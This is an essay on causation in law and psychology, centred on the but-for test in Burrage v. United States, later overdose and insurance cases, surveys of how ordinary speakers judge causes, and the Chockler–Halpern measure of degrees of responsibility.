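Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, smoked marijuana on the morning of 14 April 2010 and later injected stolen oxycodone. He then bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage and injected some immediately, more around midnight, and apparently another batch before dawn. His wife found him dead a few hours later.

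A toxicologist identified traces of heroin, codeine, oxycodone and two sedatives in Banka's body. Only morphine, which the body makes from heroin, was above the normal range for medical use. The toxicologist testified that the heroin had contributed to stopping Banka's breathing, but he could not say whether Banka would have lived without it. The state's medical examiner called the death "mixed drug intoxication". She could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin either, only that his death would have been "[v]ery less likely". The trial judge told the jurors that it was enough for the heroin to be "a contributing cause", and they convicted Burrage.

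The Supreme Court reversed that part of the conviction. The statute does not define "results from", so Scalia gave the phrase its ordinary meaning, which he took to be the but-for test. He relied on a dictionary, on decisions that had read phrases such as "because of" and "by reason of" the same way, and on an analogy with baseball. If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, he wrote, everyone who knows the language and the game would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, a reader would be surprised to read that in the sports page.

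The analogy works well for the 1–0 game. But in the 5–2 game, the winners would still have won if any one of their five runs had not been scored. On Scalia's reasoning, the victory resulted from none of the runs, although the team could not have won without scoring. Each run does pass the NESS test, since any three runs are enough to beat two. The surprised reader may also be reacting to the suggestion that one early run was *the* reason for the victory, and could easily accept that the run helped to bring it about. Scalia consulted no survey of how people speak. The legal scholar James Macleod later ran one and found that ordinary speakers do not treat the but-for test as a requirement.

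The government proposed a looser rule, under which a drug need only contribute to a combination that was itself a but-for cause of death. It pointed out that at least 46 per cent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. Scalia replied that Congress could have written "contributes to", or followed five states with special rules for concurrent causes, but had done neither. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

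Scalia's strongest objection was that nobody could say how large a contribution had to be. The government's lawyers wanted to leave out causes that were "too insubstantial" but could not specify a threshold. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 per cent more likely, or 15 per cent, or five. State courts with contributing-cause rules had already reached opposite answers. In 1893 a Texas court accepted a material contribution as a cause even where other acts would have produced the result on their own. In 1991 an Arkansas court refused to find causation where the other causes were clearly sufficient and the defendant's act clearly was not. People disagree in the same way about whether the cut on the man's arm helped cause his death when he also had a mortal chest wound.

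Scalia's objection is sound, but it does not show that Banka's heroin was like the home run in the 5–2 game. The witnesses could not say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, so his death may have depended on it, though the prosecution could not prove that. In the farmhouse case, everyone knows that the house would have burned without fire A. The but-for test clears the defendant in both cases, but in Banka's it does so only because the facts are uncertain.

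Scalia noted that if one attacker fatally stabs a man while another fatally shoots him, courts will generally hold the stabber liable for homicide even though the man would have died anyway. He did not decide whether the drug statute follows that rule in cases like the farmhouse, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. The court's holding therefore covers only drugs that were not enough on their own to cause death.

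### What later courts have done with the open question

Weinstein (2019), in *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution*, argued that the ruling had not narrowed the use of the twenty-year minimum sentence.

Mark Price sold drugs containing heroin and fentanyl to a man who died with fentanyl and two antidepressants in his blood. Price argued that a jury should have to find both that the man would not have died without the drugs and that the drugs were enough to kill him on their own. In *State v. Price*, Kennedy (2020) rejected this argument for the Ohio Supreme Court and described the two as mutually exclusive theories of causation. They are mutually exclusive when several sufficient causes coincide, because none of them is then a but-for cause, but a single bullet can be both necessary and sufficient for a death. If courts required both, a dealer whose drug was deadly only in combination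 with something else could never be guilty of causing a death.

The same court returned to mixed overdoses in April 2026. A man had died about an hour after Carol Seymour bought him heroin. Ritalin, Benadryl and kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects at higher doses, were also in his body. As in Banka's case, the pathologist could not say whether he would have lived without any one of the drugs, so an appeal court threw out Seymour's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. *State v. Seymour* (Hawkins, 2026) restored the conviction without deciding whether Ohio should adopt a substantial-factor test.

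Hawkins found enough circumstantial evidence to satisfy the but-for test. Adam seems to have used the other three drugs regularly and survived, whereas his family testified that he had avoided heroin for about two years. His mother thought he was sober when he came home that day. The toxicologist found a normal amount of Benadryl, a high therapeutic amount of Ritalin, a high concentration of kratom, and as much heroin as he would expect in a death from heroin. Adam's history with the other drugs is good evidence of what would have happened on a day without heroin. Other evidence, such as heroin killing more people than Benadryl does, bears more on whether the heroin was enough to kill him. A juror could easily mistake proof that it was enough for proof that he would have lived without it.

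Federal courts have heard cases closer to the two fires. Joshua Kiernan died in December 2020 beside two empty bags that had held heroin and fentanyl, one stamped "Rite-Aid" and one unstamped. Susan Nickas admitted that the evidence connected her to the stamped bag, but argued that nothing connected her to the other and that nobody had proved which drugs killed him. A federal appeals court upheld her conviction in *United States v. Johnson* (Freeman, 2025), a decision that does not bind later panels. A reasonable jury could find that both bags came from Nickas through her associate Jeremy Johnson, and the prosecutor had argued that it therefore did not matter which bag's drugs killed Kiernan.

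*United States v. Lebarron* (Abudu, 2026) describes the clearest case of overdetermination. A woman collapsed after injecting drugs in Justin Lebarron's house, and tests found lethal levels of both fentanyl and methamphetamine. Either drug alone could have killed her. The jury nevertheless found that her use of the "mixture or substance" he had possessed or distributed was the but-for cause of her death, and the appeals court upheld two life sentences.

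Neither drug passes the but-for test by itself, but the jury's finding makes sense if the candidate cause is everything Lebarron supplied, because the victim would have lived if he had supplied none of it. This is the collectivist solution, and it works here because one person answered for both drugs. If two unconnected dealers had each sold her a lethal dose, the court would have had to judge each one separately. Scalia left open how to treat that case. If his exception does not apply, proof that the victim took two lethal drugs could clear both dealers.

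The Lebarron appeal concerned a different question, whether J.B. might have stolen the drugs. The court held that theft was no defence because the statute doesn't require proximate cause. In dissent, Judge Tjoflat imagined burglars stealing a safe from a man addicted to painkillers. One of them overdoses on the pills inside, and the man gets life in prison if a jury finds that he meant to sell some of them. Abudu herself wrote separately to urge the full court to reconsider the precedent that bound her. Without the proximate-cause stage, the test is too narrow when there are two independent dealers and very broad when there is only one.

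### Australia and the United Kingdom

The High Court of Australia took a looser view of the but-for test in *March v Stramare* (1991). A truck was parked across the centre line of an Adelaide street at about 1 a.m., with its hazard lights on, while its owner's staff loaded it. A drunk driver ran into it and sued. An appeal court dismissed his claim because it considered his own negligence the only real cause. The High Court restored the trial judge's decision, which held the driver 70 per cent responsible and the defendants 30 per cent.

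The accident needed both the parked truck and the drunk driving, so it was not overdetermined. But Chief Justice Mason used the case to deny that the but-for test was the only test of causation. He objected partly because, when two causes are each sufficient, the test counts neither as a cause, contrary to common sense. He thought that causation was a question of fact to be decided by common sense and experience, and that it inevitably involved value judgements. Justice McHugh agreed about the result but wanted to keep the but-for test, except in a few unusual cases, and to treat any further limit on liability openly as policy.

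Legislators later moved towards McHugh's view. The Civil Liability Act 2002 of New South Wales normally requires negligence to be a necessary condition of the harm. In an "exceptional case", a court may find factual causation even if the negligence was not necessary, but it must consider whether and why the negligent party should bear responsibility.

The UK Supreme Court considered redundant causes on a much larger scale in *FCA v Arch Insurance* (2021), a test case about businesses that had closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some were insured against interruption from a notifiable disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that infections elsewhere would have led the government to lock down the country anyway, so local cases had made no difference to any policyholder's losses. This argument implies, when applied to every area in turn, that no area's infections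 caused the lockdown.

The court held that every case of the disease that had occurred by the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it. Lords Hamblen and Leggatt compared the situation to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push is necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each a cause. They also overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel. Its insurers had argued that the hotel would have lost its guests even if it had not been damaged, because the hurricanes had devastated the city around it. Both judges were reversing their own earlier view, since Hamblen had been the judge in that case and Leggatt one of the arbitrators.

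The court was interpreting insurance contracts, and what counts as a cause under a contract depends partly on what the parties meant to cover. Buying a policy that paid less the further a disease spread would have made little sense. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence about causation in general than the bus example is.

### Causation, or only who should pay

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how to interpret these exceptions. Some think courts have discovered something about causation that the but-for test misses. Others think fire A did not really cause the loss, and that judges make the person who set it pay because it would be unfair not to.

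Much of what judges write favours the second reading. The Wisconsin court reasoned that it would be unjust to let two wrongdoers escape, and its exception for lightning makes sense only as a rule about compensation. Section 27 provides that each act "is regarded as" a cause, which a sceptic can take to mean that it is not one. The New South Wales statute makes responsibility part of the inquiry into causation. Hawkins quotes a 2014 decision on compensation for victims of child pornography, in which the US Supreme Court called looser causal standards "necessary in certain circumstances to vindicate the law's purposes".

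Hart once held, and later gave up, the more radical view that a sentence such as "A hit B" only assigns responsibility to A and does not describe a causal relation. Economists of law have a less radical reason to separate legal causes from ordinary ones. If liability exists to discourage harmful behaviour, a legal cause could be anything that makes harm more likely.

Moore denies that the law can rely on its own notion of causation. If criminal law punishes people because they culpably caused harm, and injury law makes them repair harm they caused, both need the real causal relation. Calling someone a cause because he ought to be liable would reverse the reasoning. Moore also thinks philosophers can learn from judges, who have no theory of causation to defend and whose decisions have consequences.

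The rulings are better evidence than the reasons judges give for them. Suppose two equally careless people set two equally dangerous fires, and one fire arrives an hour after the house has burned down. Courts do not hold the late fire-setter liable, though they would have as much reason to do so as with the early one if they cared only about blame and the owner's need for compensation. Nor does fairness explain why two careless fire-setters both pay when their fires reach the house together, while the garage and the driver in the brake case usually both escape liability. The injured pedestrian is as innocent as the owner of the house. A theory of production explains both contrasts, because the late fire delivered no heat to the house and the unrepaired brake delivered nothing to the pedestrian.

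Legal causation cannot consist only of production either, because courts hold people liable for failing to act when they had a duty to act and the harm depended on their failure. Stapleton, Wright's critic, proposes that a factual cause is either something on which the harm depended or an "actual contribution" to it. This is close to Hall's division of causation into dependence and production. Moore complains that "actual contribution" is mysterious, and the insurance case lends his complaint some support. Each person pushing the bus supplies some of the force that moves it, but a minister sees an infection in one town only as one more case in a total.

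## Whether ordinary speakers follow the but-for test

In *Burrage*, Scalia gave "results from" its ordinary meaning, which he took to be the but-for test. This is a claim about how people speak, so researchers can check it by asking them. A good deal of American law depends on the answer. In *The Causation Canon*, Sperino (2023) argues that the Supreme Court now reads any causal wording in a statute as requiring but-for causation. The Court presents this as a long-held common law principle, but Sperino finds that the rule did not exist until 2013 and was not certain until 2020.

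Hart and Honoré thought that judges might be relying on the causal judgements of "the plain man". In the philosopher Peter Lipton's summary of their model, ordinary speakers count something as a cause only if it was a but-for condition, leaving aside cases of overdetermination, which Scalia also left open. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, points out that Hart and Honoré relied only on their own intuitions about language, and recommends using psychologists' experiments instead.

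### Macleod's survey

In *Ordinary Causation* (2019), Macleod gave short stories to a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. He modelled the stories on disputes over real statutes, including the drug law in *Burrage*, a hate crimes law and Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination. Marcia McCormick describes the design in a review for the online law journal Jotwell.

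One story is based on *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, in which the Supreme Court required proof that age was a but-for cause of an employer's decision. In this story, an employer has two possible reasons for firing an employee, one of which is age. Macleod randomly assigned each participant one of four versions and asked whether the employer fired the employee "because of" age. The table sets each version beside an example with the same structure.

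| Age was | The two reasons | Similar example | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Age was enough alone, and the other reason was not | A mortal chest wound beside a cut on the arm | Cause |
| Necessary only | Neither was enough alone | Two small fires that can cross the ditch only together | Cause |
| Sufficient only | Either was enough alone | Two large fires | Not a cause |
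| Neither | The other reason was enough alone, and age was not | The cut on the arm beside the mortal chest wound | Not a cause |

Many participants found causation in cases that fail the but-for test. Wright, who defends the NESS test, reports that 74 per cent found causation when the factor was not necessary, and 60 per cent when it was neither necessary nor sufficient. According to McCormick, making the factor sufficient changed people's answers much more than making it necessary did.

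The third version is a case of overdetermination, so Macleod's survey bears directly on the two fires. The fourth version bears on what Scalia decided, since his holding covered only drugs that were not enough on their own to cause death. Most participants found causation there too, which is strong evidence that he was wrong about ordinary English, at least for the phrases in these statutes. This is surprising because Puppe's strict reading of the NESS test would not count the employee's age as a cause either. These participants agreed in effect with Wright, who counts a small discharge as a cause alongside a large one. But they may simply have taken "because of" to mean only that age was among the employer's reasons, and an employer who weighs someone's age has let it influence the decision even if the decision would have been the same without it. Nobody weighs a cut on the arm as a reason,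 so people might answer differently about the two wounds.

McCormick concludes that "because of" means "substantial factor" to the great majority of people. This finding is useful to a judge choosing between two jury instructions, but it explains less about how people reach their answers because, as Moore complained, "substantial factor" gives no standard for deciding what counts as one.

None of the four versions involves preemption. Suppose a manager would have fired an employee on Friday for being too old, but a colleague fired the employee on Monday for theft. The manager's prejudice, like Billy's throw, would have been enough, but presumably almost nobody would say that the employee lost the job because of it. Macleod's survey shows that people do not require a cause to be necessary. Sufficiency also strongly affected their answers, but without a case of preemption the survey can't show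 that people count every sufficient condition as a cause.

Small changes in the causal wording altered participants' answers even when the stories described highly blameworthy conduct, which shows that participants paid attention to the words. If they had been deciding only who deserved to lose the case, they would have had no reason to notice those changes. Their moral views could still have influenced how they understood the words, however. An employer who fires people for their age has behaved badly whether or not there was a second reason, and McCormick reports that participants' moral preferences also followed sufficiency.

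Participants in the minority were as confident as the majority that their reading was the only right one. Judges usually settle ordinary meaning by consulting a dictionary, their own sense of the language and an example such as Scalia's baseball game, so a judge who shared the minority's reading would feel just as certain of it.

### What caused it, and what would have prevented it

*The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning* (Spellman and Kincannon, 2001) challenged the assumption that jurors identify causes by imagining what would have happened without them. For many years, California's standard jury instruction defined a proximate cause as one that produces an injury and "without which the injury would not have occurred".

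Spellman and Kincannon compared cases in which several causes were each sufficient for the outcome with cases in which several causes were all necessary. People who followed the but-for jury instruction would have to say that none of the sufficient events was a cause. Spellman and Kincannon concluded from such cases that counterfactual reasoning cannot be the basis of all causal judgements.

Their argument is sound against the simple test in the jury instruction, but it does not rule out more elaborate counterfactual reasoning. Someone might imagine the house with neither fire and then add fire A, or ask whether fire A would have been enough without fire B. The model that Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted to judgements about colliding balls includes a test of the second kind.

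The psychologists Mandel and Spellman also argue, in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, that people use causal and counterfactual thinking for different purposes. On their account, people thinking about what might have been focus on ways to prevent a bad or unusual outcome, while people thinking about causes focus on things that covary with the outcome, meaning things that tend to be present when it occurs and absent when it does not. The farmer might say that the fires caused the loss of the house and that a wider ditch would have saved it, and both answers are sensible and compatible. When each of two large fires is enough to destroy the house, the answers are bound to differ for either fire taken alone, because it counts as a cause even though removing it would not have saved the house.

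David Mandel's judgement dissociation theory, proposed in 2003, separates judgements about what caused an outcome from judgements about what would have undone it. The same year, *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003) reported three experiments on whether counterfactual thinking influences causal judgements. Some participants were directed to think about how a target event might have gone differently, and others to think about what actually happened. They then judged causality, preventability, blame and control. Counterfactual and factual thinking did not differ in their effect on the causal judgements.

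A reminder to think about alternatives makes little difference to people who already do so, as people in the eye-tracking study of colliding balls seemed to. Such a reminder might therefore have no special effect even if people judged causes by the but-for test. Mandel's result counts against the idea that people need prompting to think counterfactually about causes, or that prompting changes their minds, but it does not show that they ignore alternatives.

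Jiménez-Leal offers experimental evidence against Mandel's theory and defends a close link between causal and counterfactual judgements. He argues that counterfactual thinking depends on how people represent the causes in the world. This is plausible for the farmhouse, since people need to know how fire spreads to work out what would have happened without fire A. If he is right, people could not have learned all their causal beliefs from the but-for test. But once they know what fires do in general, they could still use the test to decide whether a particular fire was a cause.

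### Necessary for a crash, but not a cause of it

Macleod found people calling something a cause although it failed the but-for test, but people also sometimes deny that something is a cause when it passes. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD* (2017), used a story by Joshua Knobe in which a company's computer system crashes if two people log in at the same time. Company policy allows Lauren to log in but forbids Jane. Both log in at the same time, and the system crashes.

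Both logins were needed for the crash, so each passes the but-for test and the NESS test. The 2005 definition by Halpern and Pearl also counts each as a cause. Livengood and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with "Lauren caused the system to crash", and with the same statement about Jane, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The participants were native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy, who took part through a website. The table gives the mean ratings from five of the 17 studies.

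| Version of the story | Participants | Lauren | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy allows Lauren to log in and forbids Jane | 72 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| No policy | 71 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| No policy, and the system's designers intended it for one user at a time | 66 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| No policy, and participants also rate the computer | 62 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| No policy, and Lauren logs in alone to a system that crashes if anyone does | 61 | 2.70 | – |

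The first row is one of many findings that people are more willing to call someone a cause if that person broke a rule. The other rows are more damaging to theories of causation. When there was no rule to break, people tended to deny that either woman caused the crash. In the last row, Lauren's login was both necessary and sufficient for the crash, given the state of the system, but people still tended to deny that she caused it.

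Livengood and colleagues argue that a rating of 2 or 3 most naturally expresses disagreement that Lauren caused the crash, not a judgement that she was a weak cause, because the scale measured agreement with a statement and its midpoint was "neutral". That seems right, but the ratings varied widely. The standard deviation in the second row was 2.14 on a seven-point scale, so some participants must have agreed that Lauren caused the crash.

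A better explanation is that people heard the statement as picking out one cause from several. Summers calls this causal selection and distinguishes it from causal involvement, which concerns whether something was a cause at all. "Lauren caused the system to crash" can sound as though it selects Lauren, and people had a better candidate in the mainframe. The same participants gave a mean rating of 6.44 to the statement that the mainframe caused the crash. Lauren's low rating was not due to this comparison, since a separate group of 40 people who rated only the statement about her gave it a mean of 1.95.

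People may also have wanted to say that Lauren helped to make the crash possible, and a scale of agreement with "caused" gave them no good way to say so. In three experiments, *Causes, Enablers and the Law* found that people distinguish those who bring about a wrongful outcome from enablers, who make it possible. They rated causers as more responsible than enablers and as deserving longer prison sentences and higher fines.

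People's answers depend on the wording. Livengood and colleagues asked another 60 people about the story in which Lauren logs in alone, but with the statement "the system crashed because Lauren logged in". The mean rating was 4.03, compared with 2.70 for "Lauren caused the system to crash". People seem to accept "because" more readily than "caused". Macleod's question about age used "because of", so some of the people who said yes to him might have said no to "The employee's age caused the firing". Similarly, people who denied that Lauren caused the crash may still have thought that her login had something to do with it.

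The system in Knobe's story needs two logins to crash, so these studies do not test overdetermination. They do raise a doubt about the usual evidence that people count both overdetermining events as causes. The stories about two fires often involve two arsonists, and the window story involves two vandals. If people call someone a cause mainly when that person has done wrong, their agreement that both arsonists caused the loss may partly reflect the arsonists' wrongdoing, not just the effects of the fires.

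### The person who orders a killing and the person who carries it out

*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) looks at degrees of causation when two people act one after the other. The researchers told British participants about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack Veronica. Ben attacks her, and she dies. At the trial, Ben says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says Ben's actions were the main cause of her death.

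Participants answered "To what extent was each defendant the cause" of the death on a scale from 0 to 100, and similar questions about blame and punishment. In the first study, with 90 people, Ben received 58.4 per cent of the causal rating on average and Adam 41.6 per cent. The second study, with 256 people, included a new version in which the victim survived the attack with a permanently damaged leg, which later led to a fatal fall. This slightly lowered both men's causal ratings, but people still rated the man who carried out the attack as more of a cause.

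In the fourth study, which used three different stories, 384 participants answered the but-for question directly by estimating the chance of the same outcome without each person. The average estimates were 14.8 per cent without the instigator and 22.6 per cent without the executor. Participants therefore regarded the instigator as slightly more necessary, yet again rated the executor as more of a cause.

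The difference between 14.8 and 22.6 is small, and another factor could easily outweigh it. The results for individual participants are more telling. The more likely they thought the outcome would have been without the instigator, the less they considered him a cause, as the but-for test would suggest. But their estimates of what would have happened without the executor, who struck the blows, did not predict how much of a cause they considered him. The but-for question therefore seems to have been irrelevant to their judgements of the executor.

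Participants put the average likelihood that the instigator would have asked someone else if the executor had refused at 68.6 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with their estimate of only a 22.6 per cent chance of the same outcome without the executor. They may have doubted that a replacement would carry out the attack. They may also have taken "the outcome" to mean this particular attack, as defenders of the but-for test do when they describe an effect more specifically.

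Cheung and colleagues suggest that physical contact with the victim may explain the higher ratings for the executor, which fits Hall's idea of production. They also mention a possibility close to Lewis's idea of influence, which is that changes in how the executor attacked would have altered the injuries more than changes in the instructions. The results therefore count against a simple but-for account of degrees of causation, but not against every theory that uses counterfactuals.

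Moral judgement also affected the ratings. In the third study, with 136 people, the difference between the two men's causal ratings was no longer significant when the instigator had meant the victim to die. In the fourth, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Criminal law in the United States and the United Kingdom doesn't treat the person who pulls the trigger as more culpable than the person who hired him, so participants were not just repeating a legal rule. But the question asked about "the cause", which encourages people to choose between the two men even if they accept both as causes. Since both men were needed, the studies don't show whether people would deny that either was a cause if a second hired killer had attacked at the same moment.

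### Whether the answers reveal what "cause" means

According to what Livengood and colleagues call the "folk attribution desideratum", a theory of causation is better the more closely it agrees with what ordinary people say about particular cases. Many philosophers rely on this idea when they reject the but-for test because of the cases of the fires or the bottle. If they do, the story of Lauren and Jane also counts against their own theories.

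Bauer and Kornmesser (2023), in *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*, describe a difficulty for anyone who treats ordinary people's answers as authoritative. If people are much more likely to agree that *a* caused *b* when *a* is responsible for *b*, then anyone who relies on their answers seems bound to accept that responsibility is part of the concept of causation. It is inconsistent to appeal to people's answers while claiming that they are mistaken on this point.

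Bauer and Kornmesser think that some of the surveys confuse causation with blame. They criticise Livengood and Sytsma (2020), *Actual causation and compositionality*, which found that people do not always accept a principle that many theories take for granted. If one event causes another through a series of steps, the principle requires each step to be an effect of the first event and a cause of the last. Livengood and Sytsma tested it with stories in which someone guilty brings about harm through an innocent person or a thing. Participants could deny that the intermediary caused the harm because they did not want to blame it. Bauer and Kornmesser ran 16 studies designed to avoid this confusion, and their results support the principle.

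David Rose helped run the studies of Lauren and Jane, but he draws a harsher conclusion in *Folk intuitions of actual causation*. He argues that two unreliable psychological processes produce ordinary judgements about actual causation, and that philosophers should reject those judgements and need not make their theories fit them.

Rose's advice would remove much of the case against the but-for test, since the objection about the two fires relies on what most people say. But responsibility can't explain all of those judgements. Northcott's participants counted a meteorite as a cause even though it had a backup and nobody was to blame for it. Nobody was to blame in the films of colliding balls either, yet people rated overdetermining balls highly whether they were asked about responsibility or about causing. Livengood and colleagues limited their claims to judgements about agents. They expect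 responsibility to matter for objects too, but say that this needs testing.

The films are therefore better evidence about overdetermination than stories about arsonists, because they leave wrongdoing out. For someone interpreting a statute, Macleod's stories are better evidence, because legislators write about dealers and employers, and people read those laws with their own ideas about wrongdoing. A philosopher can dismiss a common usage as confused, but a judge who has promised to follow ordinary meaning can't dismiss it for that reason. Surveys may still mislead the judge, as McCormick notes in her review, because they record how people speak now, and the words in an old statute may have changed meaning since the legislature chose them.

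## Sharing causal responsibility among many contributors

In many of these studies, people rated how much of a cause someone was on a scale from 0 to 100, but most theories of causation only classify something as a cause or not. This is awkward when a large group brings about an outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of his supporters helped to cause the victory, yet each seems less responsible for it than a supporter of a candidate who won 6–5. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of such degrees of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004).

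### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern start from the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, which let us remove fire B in order to test fire A. Let *k* be the smallest number of other facts that we must change, within the limits of the definition, to make an event pivotal. The event's degree of responsibility for the outcome is then

1/(*k* + 1).

An event that is not a cause gets 0.

| Case | Changes needed | Responsibility of each cause |
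|---|---|---|
| One fire burns the house down | 0 | 1 |
| Two small fires, both needed | 0 | 1 |
| Two large merged fires | 1 | 1/2 |
| A 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 |
| An 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 |
| Seven factories pollute a river, and any five would kill the fish | 2 | 1/3 |

In the 11–0 vote, one supporter could decide the result only if five of the other ten switched sides. The vote would then be 6–5, and one more switch would reverse it.

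The measure also accounts for Scalia's baseball games. The only run in a 1–0 win gets a score of 1. In a 5–2 win, a run decides the game only if two of the winning team's other runs are removed, so each of the five gets 1/3.

Degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1. Each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 vote has a degree of 1, while each of the eleven voters in an 11–0 vote has 1/6, for a total of 11/6. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern notes that the measure does not behave like a probability.

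Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on how we treat Billy's miss. If we hold fixed that his rock did not hit the bottle, the shattering depends on her throw with no further change, and she gets 1. If we rule out a miss by Billy as too abnormal, we have to remove his throw instead, which is one change, and she gets 1/2, the same as a vandal whose rock lands at the same time as another. Billy gets 0 either way. In the films of colliding balls, people rated the preempting ball higher than either of two overdetermining balls, which favours the first treatment.

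### When more people succeed than the team needs

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, apply the measure to a real death. Three police marksmen shot a barrister at his London home after a five-hour siege, when he aimed his gun at the police. According to the post-mortem, bullets had hit his brain, heart and liver, and any one of them could have killed him. Each shot becomes pivotal only if the other two are removed, so each marksman's responsibility is 1/3. The barrister's responsibility is 1, because the police would not have fired if he had not aimed the gun. An inquest found that the marksmen had acted lawfully, so they were causally responsible for the death but not to blame for it.

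Psychologists have tested the measure mostly with team games, where they can control whose success the team needs. In a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. In one version, the team won if at least one player got the number exactly right. The more changes it would have taken to make a successful player pivotal, the less credit people gave that player. Blame followed the same pattern in a version where the team won only if every player came within two of the right answer.

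A simpler explanation for this pattern is that people divide a fixed amount of credit or blame equally among everyone who succeeded or failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, designed a task that separates the two explanations. Four chefs on a television show each cook one dish, and the team wins if at least one of the two starters succeeds and both the main course and the dessert succeed. In the scenario the team loses, and 83 students in Jerusalem rated how much each chef was to blame on a seven-point scale. The table shows the results for one starter chef, whose dish failed every time.

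| Which other dish succeeded | Changes needed to make this chef pivotal | Chockler–Halpern measure | Equal split | Mean blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 |
| The other starter | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 |
| The main course | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 |

The chef's blame fell when the other starter succeeded. That colleague had already supplied what this chef failed to supply, so the failure mattered less. If blame were split equally, it would have risen by the same amount whichever colleague succeeded, because one person fewer would share it. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicts the fall, but it also predicts a rise when the main course succeeds, which did not appear. A second experiment, in which 61 students in London played a computer game with the same structure, gave the same two results. Blame did rise, from 5.75 to 6.95 out of 10, when both of the necessary colleagues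 succeeded and the player became pivotal.

When all four dishes failed, people blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs, although two changes would make any of the four pivotal. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways to make each chef pivotal. A starter chef becomes pivotal only if the main course and the dessert both succeed. The dessert chef becomes pivotal if the main course succeeds along with either starter, which is two routes. They therefore replaced *k* with a figure that gets smaller as routes are added. For two routes of two changes each, it is

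1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1,

which raises the dessert chef's responsibility from 1/3 to 1/2. A third experiment, with 40 people and a new team structure, supported the revision. The player with an extra route to being pivotal received 19.25 out of 20 for blame, against 15.35 for a player who was just as few changes away but had only one route.

### How critical someone was beforehand

The measure gives every pivotal person the same score. Suppose several bystanders watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped. Each is pivotal, because the victim would have been safe if that person had stepped in, so each scores 1 no matter how many bystanders there are. But people feel less responsible for helping when others who could also help are present.

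Lagnado and colleagues think people also consider how critical a person was, meaning how important that person's contribution seemed before anyone acted. A lone bystander is fully critical, and one of three is much less so. But if it would take all three bystanders to stop three attackers, each bystander would be fully critical.

Their own experiment varied the two factors separately. They asked 40 people about a game show in which contestants had to click on a moving dot often enough. The teams differed in size and in which players had to succeed for the team to win. Participants first rated how critical player A was to each team, and later saw who had succeeded and rated how responsible A was for the result. Ratings of how critical A was had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a simple rule, which gives 1 to a player the team cannot win without and divides 1 equally among players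 who can stand in for one another.

A more mathematical alternative, the probability that a player will be pivotal, did worse, at 0.62. In a team of three where each player has an even chance of success, that probability is 1/4 whether the team needs one success or all three, but people think a player is much more critical when all three must succeed.

How responsible people thought A was depended on both how many changes were needed to make A pivotal and how critical A was. With the team's structure unchanged, A's mean rating was 48 out of 100 when two changes were needed, 58 when one was, and 82 and 90 in two situations where A was already pivotal. With the number of changes held at one, the rating was 25 when A was less critical and 66 when A was more critical. In some comparisons, A's criticality outweighed everything else. When four players all failed, people held A more responsible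 if the team had needed all four to succeed than if it had needed only one. The Chockler–Halpern measure gives the opposite order, with 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The table shows how well different predictors matched the responsibility ratings. Lagnado and colleagues fitted the weights in the combined models to the data.

| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
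|---|---|---|
| Chance of being pivotal, judged beforehand | 0.59 | 24.4 |
| Simple rule for how critical a player was | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| Whether the player was pivotal (the but-for test) | 0.74 | 36.1 |
| Chockler–Halpern measure | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Simple rule and but-for test | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Simple rule and Chockler–Halpern measure | 0.90 | 10.8 |

This is good evidence that people consider both what they expected of a player and what difference the player made. It is weaker evidence for the exact fractions, because the but-for test does almost as well once the model also includes how critical the player was, and the two made nearly the same predictions for the situations in this experiment. The best reason to prefer the graded measure is that the but-for test assigns no responsibility to a player who was not pivotal, whereas people gave such players ratings of around 50.

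People also distinguished between pivotal players who were equally critical. They blamed A more for a loss when it would have taken three changes to stop A from being pivotal (95) than when it would have taken one (84). The measure gives A a value of 1 in both cases because it counts only the changes needed to make a player pivotal.

### Votes, and how fast responsibility shrinks

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, tested the original voting example. They showed 208 people a selection from 170 scenarios in which committees of three or five members voted, with different numbers of votes required. People rated a voter as more responsible the closer the vote came to being pivotal, and also when the vote was unexpected.

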